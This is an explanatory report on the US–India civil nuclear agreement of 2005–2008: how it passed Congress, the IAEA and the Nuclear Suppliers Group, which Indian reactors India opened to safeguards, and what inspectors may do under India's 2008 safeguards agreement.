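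The NSG adopted its 1992 rule on comprehensive safeguards at Washington's urging. Dean Rust, a retired State Department official, explains the reasoning in *Questions Linger about India's Safeguards* (2008). NPT members had long wanted preference over outsiders in civil nuclear trade, both in return for giving up the right to nuclear weapons and as an incentive for others to join. Most countries with unsafeguarded programmes eventually gave them up, but India did not. The rule also depended on its members' restraint. Russia sent nuclear fuel to India in January 2001 over the objections of 32 of the group's 34 members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

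### What each side wanted

By 2005 India was running out of uranium for the reactors it already had. Perkovich (2005), in *Faulty Promises*, reported that operators had cut the reactors' output for lack of fuel, and that Indian ore was so poor that fuel made from it cost six to seven times as much as imported fuel. India's nuclear planners had long missed their targets. In 1954 they promised 8,000 megawatts by 1980–81, but half a century later the plants produced about 2,700. Yet the planners were promising 20,000 megawatts by 2020, which was impossible without imports.

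Rust writes that India also wanted acceptance as a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT and had long sought a change in the supply rules as a way to gain it.

The American motives were mostly strategic. Perkovich, a historian of India's bomb at the Carnegie Endowment, attributes the policy to a handful of officials around Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. They saw India as a rising democratic power that could help balance China, and thought the old technology bans stood in the way of a partnership. They also believed that non-proliferation rules should treat good and bad actors differently, and that equal rules for all were a waste of effort because bad actors would cheat anyway.

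It was less obvious that the partnership had to be based on nuclear power, which made up under 3 percent of India's generating capacity. Jim Leach, a Republican congressman, said at a hearing in 2005 that every member he knew wanted warmer relations with India but few were pushing for the nuclear commitment. He suggested backing India for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council instead. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Burns gave a reason two months later, when he told senators that India had made nuclear cooperation the central issue.

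### The joint statement of 18 July 2005

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the exchange in Washington. In the text published by Bush and Singh (2005), in *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*, Bush undertook to seek changes in American law and to work with other governments to change the international rules. Singh said India was ready to assume the "same responsibilities and practices" as other leading nuclear countries, and listed them:

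- separating civilian from military facilities and declaring the civilian ones to the IAEA
- placing the civilian facilities under safeguards voluntarily
- signing an Additional Protocol for them
- continuing India's moratorium on nuclear tests
- working with the United States towards a treaty to end production of bomb material
- keeping enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it
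- controlling its nuclear and missile-related exports by international standards.

Nobody could block the statement, since it bound neither country. The small American team had also kept other departments, Congress and allied governments largely out of the drafting. Perkovich thinks the team knew a long review would have weakened the plan. Once both leaders had staked their credibility on it, critics had little chance of changing the terms.

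The list did not include a halt to making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. All five recognised nuclear powers had stopped making them, although China had not announced this as a policy. India promised only to work for a treaty to end this production, which could take decades to negotiate. Washington went ahead without a halt, and accounts differ on whether it had wanted more. Perkovich quotes an unnamed observer who said that American officials deliberately did not ask for a halt because they wanted India to have a bigger arsenal as a counterweight to China. Rust writes that the administration did seek a stronger commitment, such as a halt or safeguards on every power reactor, and that India refused. Perkovich was writing two months after the summit and Rust three years later, so Washington may have asked only once the detailed talks had begun.

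Eleven days after the summit, Singh defended the statement in the Indian parliament (Singh 2005, *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh in Parliament on his Visit*). He repeated word for word a sentence promising that nothing in the deal limited the weapons programme, and said the government would allow no shortage of fissile material for it, now or later. He also presented the deal as consistent with India's old complaint about unequal treaties, arguing that India had secured "the principle of non-discrimination" because it would take on the same obligations and receive the same benefits as the nuclear powers. Every Indian step would depend on a matching American one.

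### The Hyde Act and the 123 agreement

American law gave Congress two chances to stop the deal. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement before any major nuclear trade and sets nine conditions for that agreement, including comprehensive safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states. A president may exempt an agreement from a condition, but both chambers must then approve the agreement. India's weapons programme and its 1998 tests had triggered separate bans on exports.

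The first vote produced the Hyde Act, which let the president waive the requirement for comprehensive safeguards and the penalties for India's past nuclear activities. Bush first had to certify seven things, including a credible plan for separating India's facilities, progress on an Additional Protocol, and a consensus decision by the NSG to permit the trade. The House passed its version 359 to 68, the Senate passed its own 85 to 12, and Bush signed the final law on 18 December 2006.

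At this stage, Congress could have made cooperation conditional on India halting production of weapons material. Howard Berman, a Democratic congressman, proposed two amendments in committee that would have limited cooperation until India stopped, and the committee defeated the first by 32 votes to 13, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* (2006). The text Congress passed kept the goal only as a statement of policy that the United States should seek a moratorium by India, Pakistan and China at the earliest possible date and meanwhile encourage India not to increase its unsafeguarded production. When Bush signed the law, he declared that he would treat its policy statements as advisory.

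The Act was much firmer about testing. The section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Inoperability of determination and waivers* (2006) ends the waivers if the president determines that India has exploded a nuclear device after 18 December 2006. Other passages were awkward for an Indian government to defend at home. They referred to cooperating with a country whose foreign policy was "congruent to that of the United States", and made it American policy to enlist India in isolating Iran.

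The two governments announced the text of their bilateral agreement, known as the 123 agreement, on 27 July 2007. It does not mention nuclear tests. Either side may end the agreement for any reason on a year's notice, and may stop cooperating sooner if consultations fail. In those consultations, the two must consider whether a changed security environment, or similar actions by other states, led to the dispute. India could therefore argue that a test responding to a Chinese or Pakistani one should be excused. The United States could still end the agreement and take back the equipment and material it had supplied.

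India did well on other points. The agreement allowed it to reprocess American-origin fuel in a new safeguarded plant, once the two sides had agreed on procedures. It also included promises of help with fuel supply. Rust notes that the United States had never given such favourable terms on these matters to any other partner, including allies that had belonged to the NPT for decades.

### The Indian confidence vote and the IAEA Board

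India's government can conclude international agreements without parliament's approval, but it needs a parliamentary majority to stay in office. Singh's coalition depended on the Left Front, a group of communist and other left-wing parties that opposed the deal. These parties threatened to withdraw their support if he opened safeguards talks with the IAEA, and for months his officials said they would not risk an early election over the deal.

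In November 2007 the Left Front let the talks begin, on the understanding that a joint committee would see the resulting text before it went to the IAEA's Board. The government never showed the committee the text. On 9 July 2008 the agency circulated the draft to the Board at India's request, and four Left Front parties withdrew their support the same day. Singh narrowly won the confidence vote on 22 July. The Bharatiya Janata Party, whose government had ordered the 1998 tests, also opposed the deal and said it would renegotiate the terms if it returned to power.

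The agreement next needed approval from the Board, whose 35 members usually acted by consensus, so a determined objector could at least have forced a vote. Pakistan and several others had voiced strong reservations beforehand, but on 1 August the Board approved the agreement by consensus. Former officials had asked for clarification on whether India could end inspections if its fuel supply failed, and the Board approved the text without settling that question.

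### The NSG exemption of 6 September 2008

The deal's opponents had their best chance to stop it at the NSG. The group then had 45 members and decided by consensus, so any one member could have blocked it.

On 21 August, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland jointly spoke against the American draft. In their opening statement, published by the Indian journalist Varadarajan (2008) in *NSG statement by the ‘Gang of Six’*, they recognised India's need for energy and said that their amendments drew on ideas already in UN resolutions, national laws and existing supply agreements. The Asia-Pacific Journal's *US Arm Twisting Wins India a Nuclear Waiver* reports that they asked for periodic review of India's compliance, a ban on trade in enrichment and reprocessing technology, and an end to all nuclear trade if India tested again. India accepted only the periodic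 review. It wanted what its diplomats called a "clean" exemption, and the August meeting ended without agreement.

The group met again on 4 September. In the same week Berman, by then chairman of the House foreign affairs committee, published answers the Bush administration had given him in January and asked him to keep secret. In them, the administration said that American fuel assurances were not meant to protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. Singh's opponents at home accused him of claiming the opposite. A spokesman for his Congress Party then said that India was ready to test "a hundred times" if its national interest required it.

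Foreign minister Pranab Mukherjee tried to repair the damage on 5 September with a public statement of India's position on disarmament and non-proliferation. He reaffirmed India's voluntary moratorium on testing and its promise to negotiate an Additional Protocol. According to Pacific Forum (2019), John Rood, the chief American negotiator, said the statement gave the talks "necessary reassurance and momentum". The Congressional Research Service found no new commitment in it. It may mainly have given reluctant governments something to cite when they dropped their objections.

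The second day's talks ran until 2.30 in the morning and stalled over whether the text should end trade automatically after a nuclear test. According to Pacific Forum, only Austria and Ireland were still holding out by then, though the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* also lists New Zealand among the last to yield. China reportedly encouraged the holdouts and called for a third round of talks. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, also suggested that Beijing had worked against the exemption behind the scenes. The holdouts all gave way on 6 September. One diplomat told Reuters that nobody clapped and that many delegations felt the Americans had pressured them.

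The adopted text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lets members sell nuclear goods to India for peaceful use in safeguarded civilian facilities, despite the rule on comprehensive safeguards. It lists India's commitments, including the test moratorium, and describes the new policy as "based on" them. No clause specifies what happens if India tests, but any member that thinks circumstances require it can call a meeting, and the group will then act under paragraph 16 of its general guidelines. That paragraph gives the explosion of a nuclear device as an example of a violation and allows members to agree to cut off supplies.

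New Zealand declared that an Indian nuclear test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. These statements do not bind other governments. Each government can stop its own sales, but the NSG acts by consensus, so any member can block a collective cut-off, just as any member could have vetoed the exemption in the first place.

The dispute over enrichment and reprocessing had a less one-sided outcome. The exemption keeps the existing guideline that suppliers should "exercise restraint" with such technology. A diplomat told Varadarajan (2008) that members had also been informally assured that no government currently intended to sell it to India. American officials could argue that an explicit ban was unnecessary because the group was already negotiating stricter rules for everyone. In 2011 the group agreed that buyers of this technology must belong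 to the NPT.

Mukherjee told reporters that India had won a clean waiver. He thanked the United States, France, Britain and Russia in particular in *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008). Arms Control Wonk raised the concern that India and the NSG had agreed to different things. Indian officials believed they had secured supplies that would soften the consequences of another test, while NSG members believed they had a political promise not to test and a way to isolate India if it tested.

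### The final vote in Congress

Bush sent the 123 agreement to Congress on 10 September, and Congress was due to adjourn on the 26th. The law required at least 30 days of continuous session for consultation alone. A month earlier, Squassoni (2008), in *Frequently Asked Questions about India and Nuclear Trade*, had judged approval that year highly unlikely because Congress had never set aside the normal procedure to speed up such an agreement.

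Congress did so. After the NSG's decision, France and Russia could sell to India regardless of what Congress did, so delay would mainly have hurt American companies. India added another incentive on 10 September with a letter saying it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of reactor capacity from American firms if the terms were acceptable. Berman agreed to a quick vote after Rice promised that the "highest priority" at the next NSG meeting would be a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales to states outside the NPT.

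The House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 on 27 September. In the Senate, Byron Dorgan and Jeff Bingaman proposed an amendment stating outright that American policy was to end nuclear trade if India tested a nuclear weapon. The bill's managers called this unnecessary, given the Hyde Act. The Senate rejected the amendment and approved the agreement by 86 to 13 on 1 October. The agreement entered into force on 6 December 2008.

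### Why India conceded so little

India had more bargaining power than it seemed to. It needed uranium, and only the United States could persuade the other suppliers to sell it any, but it had lived under restrictions for three decades and could refuse a bad offer without losing anything it already had. The Bush administration had also made the partnership central to its Asian policy and had publicly committed itself to a deal before settling the terms.

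Domestic opposition also helped Singh as a negotiator. Because he might lose office over the deal, he could credibly say that he could not concede more. Congress could have strengthened Bush's position in the same way, but it voted down the strictest conditions by wide margins, and India could see that the administration did not need them to win approval. Perkovich found it strange that the U.S. government accommodated India so completely when it was so unaccommodating on climate change, the test ban and other international matters.

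The small NSG states had a formal veto but little other leverage. Using it would have meant defying the United States, and probably France, Britain and Russia. China could have defied them more easily, but it seems to have preferred that another country use its veto.

### The case for the deal and the case against it

The American negotiators started from the fact that thirty years of sanctions had neither stopped India from building nuclear weapons nor brought it into the NPT. They argued that India had broken no treaty by arming itself and was better as a partner in stopping proliferation than as a target. Under the deal, inspectors would enter eight more Indian power reactors, and India would bring its export controls up to the suppliers' standard. Rice called the exemption a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". Singh told Indians that imported fuel and reactors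 would support economic growth, provide electricity to a country of more than a billion people and reduce its dependence on fossil fuels, without weakening its nuclear deterrent.

Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat who had presided over the NPT's 1995 conference, and Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, urged governments to block the deal that July. *A Nonproliferation Disaster* (Dhanapala and Kimball, 2008) argued that the deal gave India the trading rights of an NPT member without the duties. The treaty's members had endorsed comprehensive safeguards as a condition of supply at the 1995 conference, and the two men argued that exempting India would break that understanding and divide proliferators into good and bad ones. They saw no serious benefit in inspecting a few more civilian reactors while India made weapons material elsewhere.

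The critics' most damaging argument was that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. A country short of uranium must choose between electricity and bombs. If foreign suppliers fuel its power reactors, it can use more of its own uranium for weapons, even if inspectors correctly find that no imported fuel has been diverted. Dhanapala and Kimball thought this would contradict the aim of Article I of the NPT, which bans helping other states to acquire nuclear weapons. Safeguards on the imported fuel do not address this objection. India could have addressed it by halting production of weapons material, but Singh had promised parliament that the weapons programme would never go short.

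The critics were less convincing about the alternative, since keeping India out would have preserved the rule without any prospect of more inspection. Perkovich, who disliked the deal, also faulted its opponents for treating the rule as sacred when the nuclear powers were ignoring their own promise to disarm. He noted that no developing country had denounced the American plan. His compromise was to let India import fuel but not reactors until it stopped making weapons material. This would have kept some reward for NPT membership and relieved India's most urgent shortage. The extra fuel would still have freed Indian uranium for bombs, however. By September 2005 both leaders had publicly committed to full cooperation, so India had little reason to accept the compromise.

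The main terms, as they stood at the end of 2008, were these:

| Subject | What India gave | What India got | What India refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A promise to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, including six already inspected | An exemption from the NSG's rule on comprehensive safeguards | Inspection of its military plants and of the other eight power reactors |
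| Weapons material | Support for negotiating a treaty to end production | Foreign fuel for civilian reactors, with no cap on military production | Any halt to producing weapons material before such a treaty |
| Nuclear tests | A repeated voluntary moratorium | An NSG exemption with no automatic cut-off after a test | Signing the CTBT, or any other legal ban on testing |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | A promise not to export the technology to states without it | American consent in principle to reprocess US-origin fuel in a new safeguarded plant | An explicit ban on buying the technology itself |
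| Trade and its rules | Export controls matching NSG guidelines, and a stated intention to buy American reactors | Access to foreign reactors and fuel, and consultation on changes to NSG rules | Joining the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state |

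## How India chose which facilities to open to inspection

India promised in July 2005 to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, but did not specify which were civilian until its Separation Plan. Prime Minister Singh presented a first version to parliament on 7 March 2006. The final version, which named the reactors and set a year for each, followed on 11 May. India sent the plan to the IAEA on 25 July 2008, a week before the Board voted on the safeguards agreement, and the IAEA circulated it to member states as INFCIRC/731, *Communication dated 25 July 2008 received from the Permanent Mission of India* (2008).

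### The criteria

Sorting the facilities was awkward because India had never run separate civilian and military programmes. Its weapons work grew out of research on nuclear power and remained "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme", according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (March 2006). Officials considered the nature of a facility, the work done there, the importance of its materials to national security, and its location. The government described the decision as "solely an Indian determination".

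It then turned these factors into rules:

- The overarching test was whether IAEA safeguards on a facility would harm India's national security.
- A facility could go on the civilian list only if it would do no strategic work after the separation.
- A facility inside a "larger hub of strategic significance" stayed off the list, even if it did no strategic work itself.

The choice also had to be affordable, leave the three-stage thorium plan intact, and be acceptable to parliament and the public.

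The resulting definition is circular. A facility is civilian if India has decided that it is not relevant to its strategic programme, regardless of how the facility is used. A reactor can therefore supply the public grid for decades without being civilian in this sense. The government called grid connection irrelevant to the exercise because any power reactor needs a grid to run smoothly. The plan also contains no threshold, such as reactor size or fuel type, that an outsider could apply to reach the same list.

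India's treatment of two research reactors illustrates these rules. The fuel core of the small Apsara reactor came from France, but the reactor stood inside the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Mumbai, which also serves the weapons programme. India said it would move the core out of the centre and place it under safeguards in 2010, so inspectors would not need to enter the site. The CIRUS reactor had made the plutonium for the 1974 explosion. India promised to close it permanently in 2010 instead of opening it to inspection.

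### Fourteen reactors in, eight out

In 2006 India had 22 thermal power reactors (ordinary reactors, not breeders) in operation or under construction, and it offered to open 14 of them to inspection. *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan* (Government of India, 2006) gives the schedule, and *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism* (Ahmed, 2017) lists the eight that India kept out.

| Power station | Already covered by safeguards | Newly offered, with planned year | Kept out |
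|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur | Units 1 and 2 | None | Units 3 and 4 |
| Rajasthan | Units 1 and 2 | Unit 5 (2007), unit 6 (2008), units 3 and 4 (2010) | None |
| Kudankulam | Units 1 and 2 | None | None |
| Kakrapar | None | Units 1 and 2 (2012) | None |
| Narora | None | Units 1 and 2 (2014) | None |
| Madras | None | None | Units 1 and 2 |
| Kaiga | None | None | Units 1 to 4 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 8 |

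Six of the 14 reactors would have been under safeguards anyway, because foreign countries had supplied them on that condition. In *Nonproliferation Benefits of India Deal Remain Elusive*, Carlson (2015), a former head of Australia's safeguards office, therefore puts the net gain at eight reactors. The six include the two Kudankulam units, which were still under construction in 2006, because India had signed a safeguards agreement for a Soviet-supplied power station in 1988. The IAEA includes that agreement in its list of agreements with India.

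The government argued that a fair assessment should consider capacity as well as the number of reactors, since most Indian reactors were small, at about 220 megawatts. By capacity, the safeguarded share of thermal power would rise from 19 percent to 65 percent by 2014. But more than half of the increase would come from the two Kudankulam reactors, which India had to open anyway. They would add 2,000 megawatts to the safeguarded total, and the eight newly offered reactors would add 1,760.

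India did not explain the eight exclusions individually. The hub rule fits the Madras station, which shares the Kalpakkam site with the breeder reactors. It does not explain Tarapur, where India listed two reactors and left out two others, and India identified no strategic hub at Kaiga in its plan. Ahmed thinks India left out nearly every plant that could produce weapons material so that it could draw on them at any time. The eight reactors run on Indian uranium, so no foreign supplier has a claim on the plutonium in their spent fuel.

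Apart from six foreign-supplied reactors, India had 16 of its own, and it opened exactly half of them to inspection. The even split looks at least partly like a bargain, though technical criteria could also have produced it. Washington had asked for more reactors to be included, according to Rust, and Singh had to convince a parliament that suspected the plan would weaken the deterrent.

### The breeders and the fuel plants

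The breeders were the hardest part of the negotiation. In January 2006 the United States was still unwilling to accept India's position on them, according to a report in *The Hindu* that Ahmed cites. In the end, India kept both the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor and a smaller test breeder closed to inspection. In its plan, India explained that the technology was still at the research stage and would take time to mature.

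Anil Kakodkar, who headed the Department of Atomic Energy, said that "the Fast Breeder Program just cannot be put on the civilian list", citing long-term energy security and the minimum credible deterrent. The plan's reason was that breeders were still at the research stage, so a mature breeder could later join the list. But a breeder needed for the deterrent would have to stay off it for as long as India has nuclear weapons. The prototype started up in April 2026 outside safeguards, which fits Kakodkar's account better.

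Ahmed's inventory of other excluded plants includes:

- all uranium enrichment
- reprocessing, apart from one plant at Tarapur
- Dhruva, a reactor near Mumbai that makes plutonium for weapons
- a prototype reactor for submarines
- about 5 tons of plutonium already separated from power-reactor fuel, which India designated as strategic.

India made an exception at Tarapur but agreed to inspection there only in "campaign" mode, meaning while the plant handles safeguarded fuel.

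India offered six fuel plants at Hyderabad and the spent-fuel pools at Tarapur and Rajasthan. It also declared some facilities civilian without offering them for inspection. Three heavy-water plants were in this group, as were nine research bodies that the government called "safeguards-irrelevant", among them a mathematics institute and a cancer hospital. Ahmed points out that a substantial part of India's programme is now nominally civilian but closed to inspectors, which one would not expect from the idea of separating it into civilian and military halves.

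India's 2006 list was nearly the reverse of what its diplomat Trivedi had proposed in 1967, which was to inspect only enrichment and reprocessing plants. India opened power reactors and the plants that make their fuel, but kept inspectors out of almost all the facilities that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which mattered most by Trivedi's standard. India was not breaking its word, because his offer had depended on the nuclear powers accepting the same rule.

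### How the list grew

The Separation Plan stated India's intentions, but safeguards under the 2008 agreement begin only when India notifies the IAEA of a facility in writing. The facility is then listed in the agreement's Annex. The Annex was empty when the agreement entered into force in May 2009, and India sent its first notification five months later. The IAEA's August 2020 edition of the Annex gives the date of every entry.

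| India's notification | Facilities | Entries so far |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2009 | Six fuel plants at Hyderabad; Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2, Kudankulam 1–2 | 12 |
| 19 October 2009 | Rajasthan 5–6 | 14 |
| 9 March 2010 | Rajasthan 3–4 | 16 |
| 3 December 2010 | Kakrapar 1–2 | 18 |
| 11 December 2012 | Spent-fuel store at Tarapur | 19 |
| 11 March 2014 | Nuclear material store at Tarapur | 20 |
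| 12 December 2014 | Narora 1–2 | 22 |
| 11 September 2017 | Kakrapar 3–4 | 24 |
| 7 May 2018 | Kudankulam 3–4 | 26 |
| 23 December 2019 | Rajasthan 7–8 | 28 |
| 13 August 2020 | Fuel plant at Kota, Rajasthan | 29 |

India put all 14 promised reactors under safeguards by the 2014 deadline, the last with less than three weeks to spare. The first eight were later than planned because the agreement itself was late, but Kakrapar 1 and 2 were two years early. India's record on other facilities is less consistent. It had promised to add the Rajasthan spent-fuel pool by 2009, but in August 2020 the Annex still had no separate entry for it. The Annex had no separate entry for the Apsara core either, although India may have put that fuel in the Tarapur store.

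Another addition to the list followed on 13 January 2023, and the IAEA's index of the agreement's documents listed no later one as of September 2025. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses sensitive exports, refers exporters to the Annex to find out which Indian plants are under safeguards.

The entries since 2017 matter because the plan did not strictly require all of them. India had promised to open all future civilian reactors to inspection, but it alone could decide which reactors were civilian. It had little choice about Kudankulam 3 and 4, because Russia supplied them, but it was free to refuse inspection of its own new 700-megawatt reactors. Ahmed predicted in May 2017 that the four then under construction would add to India's unsafeguarded capacity. Instead, India notified the IAEA of Kakrapar 3 and 4 that September and of Rajasthan 7 and 8 two years later.

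Ahmed's mistake is understandable, because work on the four reactors had begun in 2010 and 2011 and India had still not added them to the Annex years later. In December 2018 a minister told parliament that four unfinished reactors were outside safeguards (Department of Atomic Energy, *Nuclear Facilities Under IAEA Safeguards*, 2018). Rajasthan 7 and 8 must have been two of those unfinished reactors, and both were in the Annex a year later. A reactor's absence from the Annex during construction is therefore weak evidence of India's plans for it. India most likely listed the new reactors to secure fuel, because only safeguarded plants may use imported uranium and a 700-megawatt reactor needs a lot of it.

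By April 2026, 16 operating reactors with a combined capacity of 6,380 megawatts were under safeguards (Outlook Business, *India aims to expand nuclear capacity from 8.78 GW currently*). They made up about 73 percent of India's nuclear capacity, which totaled 8,780 megawatts across 24 operating reactors (IANS, *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity*, August 2026). That share will grow when Rajasthan 8, where operators began loading fuel in September, starts up (World Nuclear News, *Indian plants celebrate fuel loading milestones*, 2026). The other eight reactors, with 2,400 megawatts, are the same eight that India excluded in 2006. The safeguarded share has risen entirely through new construction, as India has not moved any of the excluded reactors to the list.

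### What other states accept

Singh promised that India would assume the same responsibilities as other leading nuclear countries. Ten years later, Carlson compared India's commitments with those of the five nuclear-weapon states. The table shows the main differences as of 2015 and also covers the NPT's other members.

| Subject | India | The five nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT |
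|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities open to inspection | Those that India lists | Certain facilities in China and Russia, all civilian ones in Britain and the United States, with France in between | All that hold nuclear material |
| Where inspectors go | Every listed facility | A limited number that the IAEA picks | Wherever there is nuclear material to check |
| Imported nuclear material | Under safeguards if the supply agreement requires it | All under safeguards | All under safeguards |
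| Additional Protocol | Applies to no facility | Applies at least to joint projects with non-nuclear-weapon states (China, Russia), at most to all civilian facilities (Britain, United States) | Full model text, where the state has accepted it |
| Making material for weapons | Continues | Four have declared a halt, and China appeared to have stopped | Forbidden |
| Test ban | Not signed | Signed by all five | Signed by nearly all |

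India's record on inspections compares better with those of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty than its critics usually admit. Carlson says India has placed a larger proportion of its facilities under safeguards than China or Russia, though a far smaller one than Britain or the United States. The IAEA inspects all the facilities India has placed under safeguards, but only a few of those listed by the five, because it lacks the money to inspect more.

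Carlson's harshest criticism is of India's Additional Protocol. India had promised one for its civilian facilities, but the one it concluded covers none of them, which he calls a "blatant dishonoring of a specific commitment". China and Russia accept little under their protocols, but still more than India does.

India's arrangement differs most from those of the states that gave up nuclear weapons. If such a state has comprehensive safeguards and applies the full Additional Protocol, the IAEA can eventually conclude that all nuclear material in the country has remained in peaceful use. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, counted 134 of these states with a protocol in force in November 2022. The IAEA could not reach that conclusion about India even if India followed every rule at the listed plants, because inspectors never see the others.

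### Who has been treated unfairly?

Carlson complains, much as Dhanapala and Kimball did in 2008, that India is "gaining the benefits of the NPT without any of the obligations". India has made no legal promise to pursue disarmament, though even the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have. When Carlson wrote, only India, Pakistan and North Korea were still making material for nuclear weapons.

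The Indian complaint is that India is bound more tightly than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In the Separation Plan, India accepted safeguards on its civilian facilities "in perpetuity" in return for assurances about fuel. The five made their offers voluntarily and can withdraw a facility from the list. If India had the same responsibilities as the United States, it could do so too. In 2018 T. Subbarami Reddy, a member of India's upper house, asked the government whether safeguards would damage the country's security and how India might withdraw from them in the national interest. The minister said that safeguards would not harm security and that the agreement had adequate provisions for ending them on a facility. Carlson, however, regards a listing as irreversible.

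Both complaints can be true, because they concern different plants. India has accepted stricter terms than the five at the facilities on its list, but almost no terms at the rest. I think the evidence favours Carlson, because excluding a plant matters more in a country that is still making bomb material than in one that has stopped. If Britain withdrew a civilian reactor from inspection, its arsenal would change little, whereas the eight reactors that India kept off its list could supply its weapons programme.

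The Indian argument also leaves out the non-nuclear-weapon states, which have the strongest grounds for complaint because they gained access to trade by accepting the obligations that India avoided. Pakistan and Israel, which are also outside the treaty, have the narrower objection that the suppliers have given neither of them an exemption.

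## What inspectors may do under the 2008 agreement

India decides which plants the inspectors see. At a listed plant, inspectors have roughly the powers that the agency has held under item-specific agreements since the 1960s. They can audit records, measure and sample nuclear material, and visit the larger plants without notice. Paragraph 1 bans military use of the items the agreement covers, as is usual in item-specific agreements, and in paragraph 2 the agency undertakes to ensure, "as far as it is able", that India complies with the ban.

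Little of the agreement's text is original. In its cover note to the Board on the draft, the IAEA (2008) explained that the negotiators had used the guidance for INFCIRC/66-type agreements. Long passages repeat the model for those agreements, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), word for word. Many of the new clauses specify who makes a particular decision.

### How a plant comes under inspection

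India must file a declaration of its civilian facilities, but only after India itself has determined that "all conditions conducive" to the agreement's objective are in place (paragraph 13). The agreement does not define these conditions, though its preamble discusses reliable access to foreign fuel at length. Inspectors gain access to a facility only if India also writes to the agency to offer it, which India does "on the basis of its sole determination" (paragraph 14). The facility comes under the agreement on the day the agency receives the letter.

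The agency cannot refuse a plant India offers or ask for a different one, even though its staff estimated in 2008 that safeguards at one additional facility would cost it about €1.2 million in the first year. Other plants are listed instantly, but if India ever offered an enrichment plant, the two sides would first have to agree on how to inspect it (paragraph 86), because neither the 2008 agreement nor the 1968 model has special procedures for such plants.

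Under the 1968 model, a state that volunteered its own plants had to conclude a safeguards agreement covering them. India asked instead for an "umbrella agreement," to which it can add plants by letter. It already had six older agreements with the IAEA, according to *An Overview of Important Features of India's Safeguards Agreement (INFCIRC/754)* by Ramakumar, a retired official of India's Department of Atomic Energy. If the other parties to an old agreement consent, India can suspend it and move the plants to the new one (paragraph 22). Ramakumar recalls that the change took almost three years of preparation. Plant operators had to learn new accounting formats and electronic reporting, and remote monitoring of a nuclear material store was difficult to install.

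### How imports bring inspectors with them

Paragraph 11 sets out what the agreement covers:

- every facility listed in the Annex
- nuclear material, other material such as heavy water, equipment and components supplied to India, where a supply arrangement requires safeguards on them
- nuclear material that India produces, processes or uses in a listed facility or by means of those imports
- material that India has substituted for safeguarded material
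- any other place in India while it holds safeguarded items.

India's "sole determination" governs the Annex but not imports. If a foreign company sells India uranium under an agreement that requires safeguards, the uranium is covered from the start, whether or not India lists another plant. India must report its arrival within four weeks (paragraph 15).

Suppose India wanted to burn that uranium in a reactor at Kaiga, which it has kept off the list. It would have to tell the agency beforehand, let it review the reactor's design, and wait for confirmation that the agency had arranged to apply safeguards there (paragraph 34). The reactor would then be open to inspection for as long as it held safeguarded material. Safeguards would also cover the plutonium that formed in the fuel and any plutonium that India later produced with it. Apart from some limited exemptions and exchanges, inspectors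 can follow the uranium wherever India sends it. The simplest way to keep them out of a plant is to run it on Indian material, as India does at its eight excluded reactors.

This rule depends on the terms of the supply contracts. The NPT obliges all the established uranium exporters to insist on safeguards, but Carlson wrote in 2015 that it was not known whether every country selling uranium to India did so.

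### Design information, records and reports

Inspectors need to know how a plant works before they can tell whether material is missing from it. The agency therefore reviews the design of each reactor or processing plant, as early as possible and again before any significant modification (paragraphs 39–41). It may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and the sole purpose of the review must be to check that safeguards will work there. These rules all come from the 1968 model.

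Paragraph 42, which is not in that model, lets India keep design information on its own territory if it regards the information as sensitive. IAEA staff can examine it there. The IAEA's 1971 model for comprehensive safeguards contains a similar provision, so this privilege is not unique to India.

India and the agency agree on a system of records for each plant, based on India's proposals. Accounting records cover the nuclear material, and operating records cover the plant's operation. India keeps both for at least two years and compiles reports from them. An accounting report gives the receipts, transfers and stock of safeguarded material, with its composition and location. An operating report describes how India has used the plant and, as far as possible, what it plans to do next. India must submit between two and twelve reports a year for a reactor, and one a month for a reprocessing,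 conversion or fuel-fabrication plant.

India must also send a special report without delay if an accident may have damaged or destroyed safeguarded material, or if more has gone missing than normal losses explain. These two cases come from the 1968 model. The 2008 agreement adds a third (paragraph 52(c)), any disruption at a listed plant that results from a "material violation or breach" of an arrangement to which India is a party. This clause would mainly give India a formal way to record that a supplier had failed to deliver, and has little to do with detecting diversion.

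Outsiders see almost none of this information. The agency may publish summarised lists of safeguarded items if the Board decides to. Publishing anything more also requires the consent of all the states directly concerned (paragraph 8). The same restriction appears in the 1968 text, so it was not written to protect India.

### Routine and special inspections

On a routine inspection, inspectors may audit the records and reports, measure and sample the nuclear material, test the plant's instruments and check its operations (paragraph 59). They may not run the plant or give orders to its staff. They may visit a new plant before it starts up to confirm that it matches the design the agency reviewed. The agency must keep the number, length and intensity of its visits to the minimum that effective safeguards require (paragraph 57).

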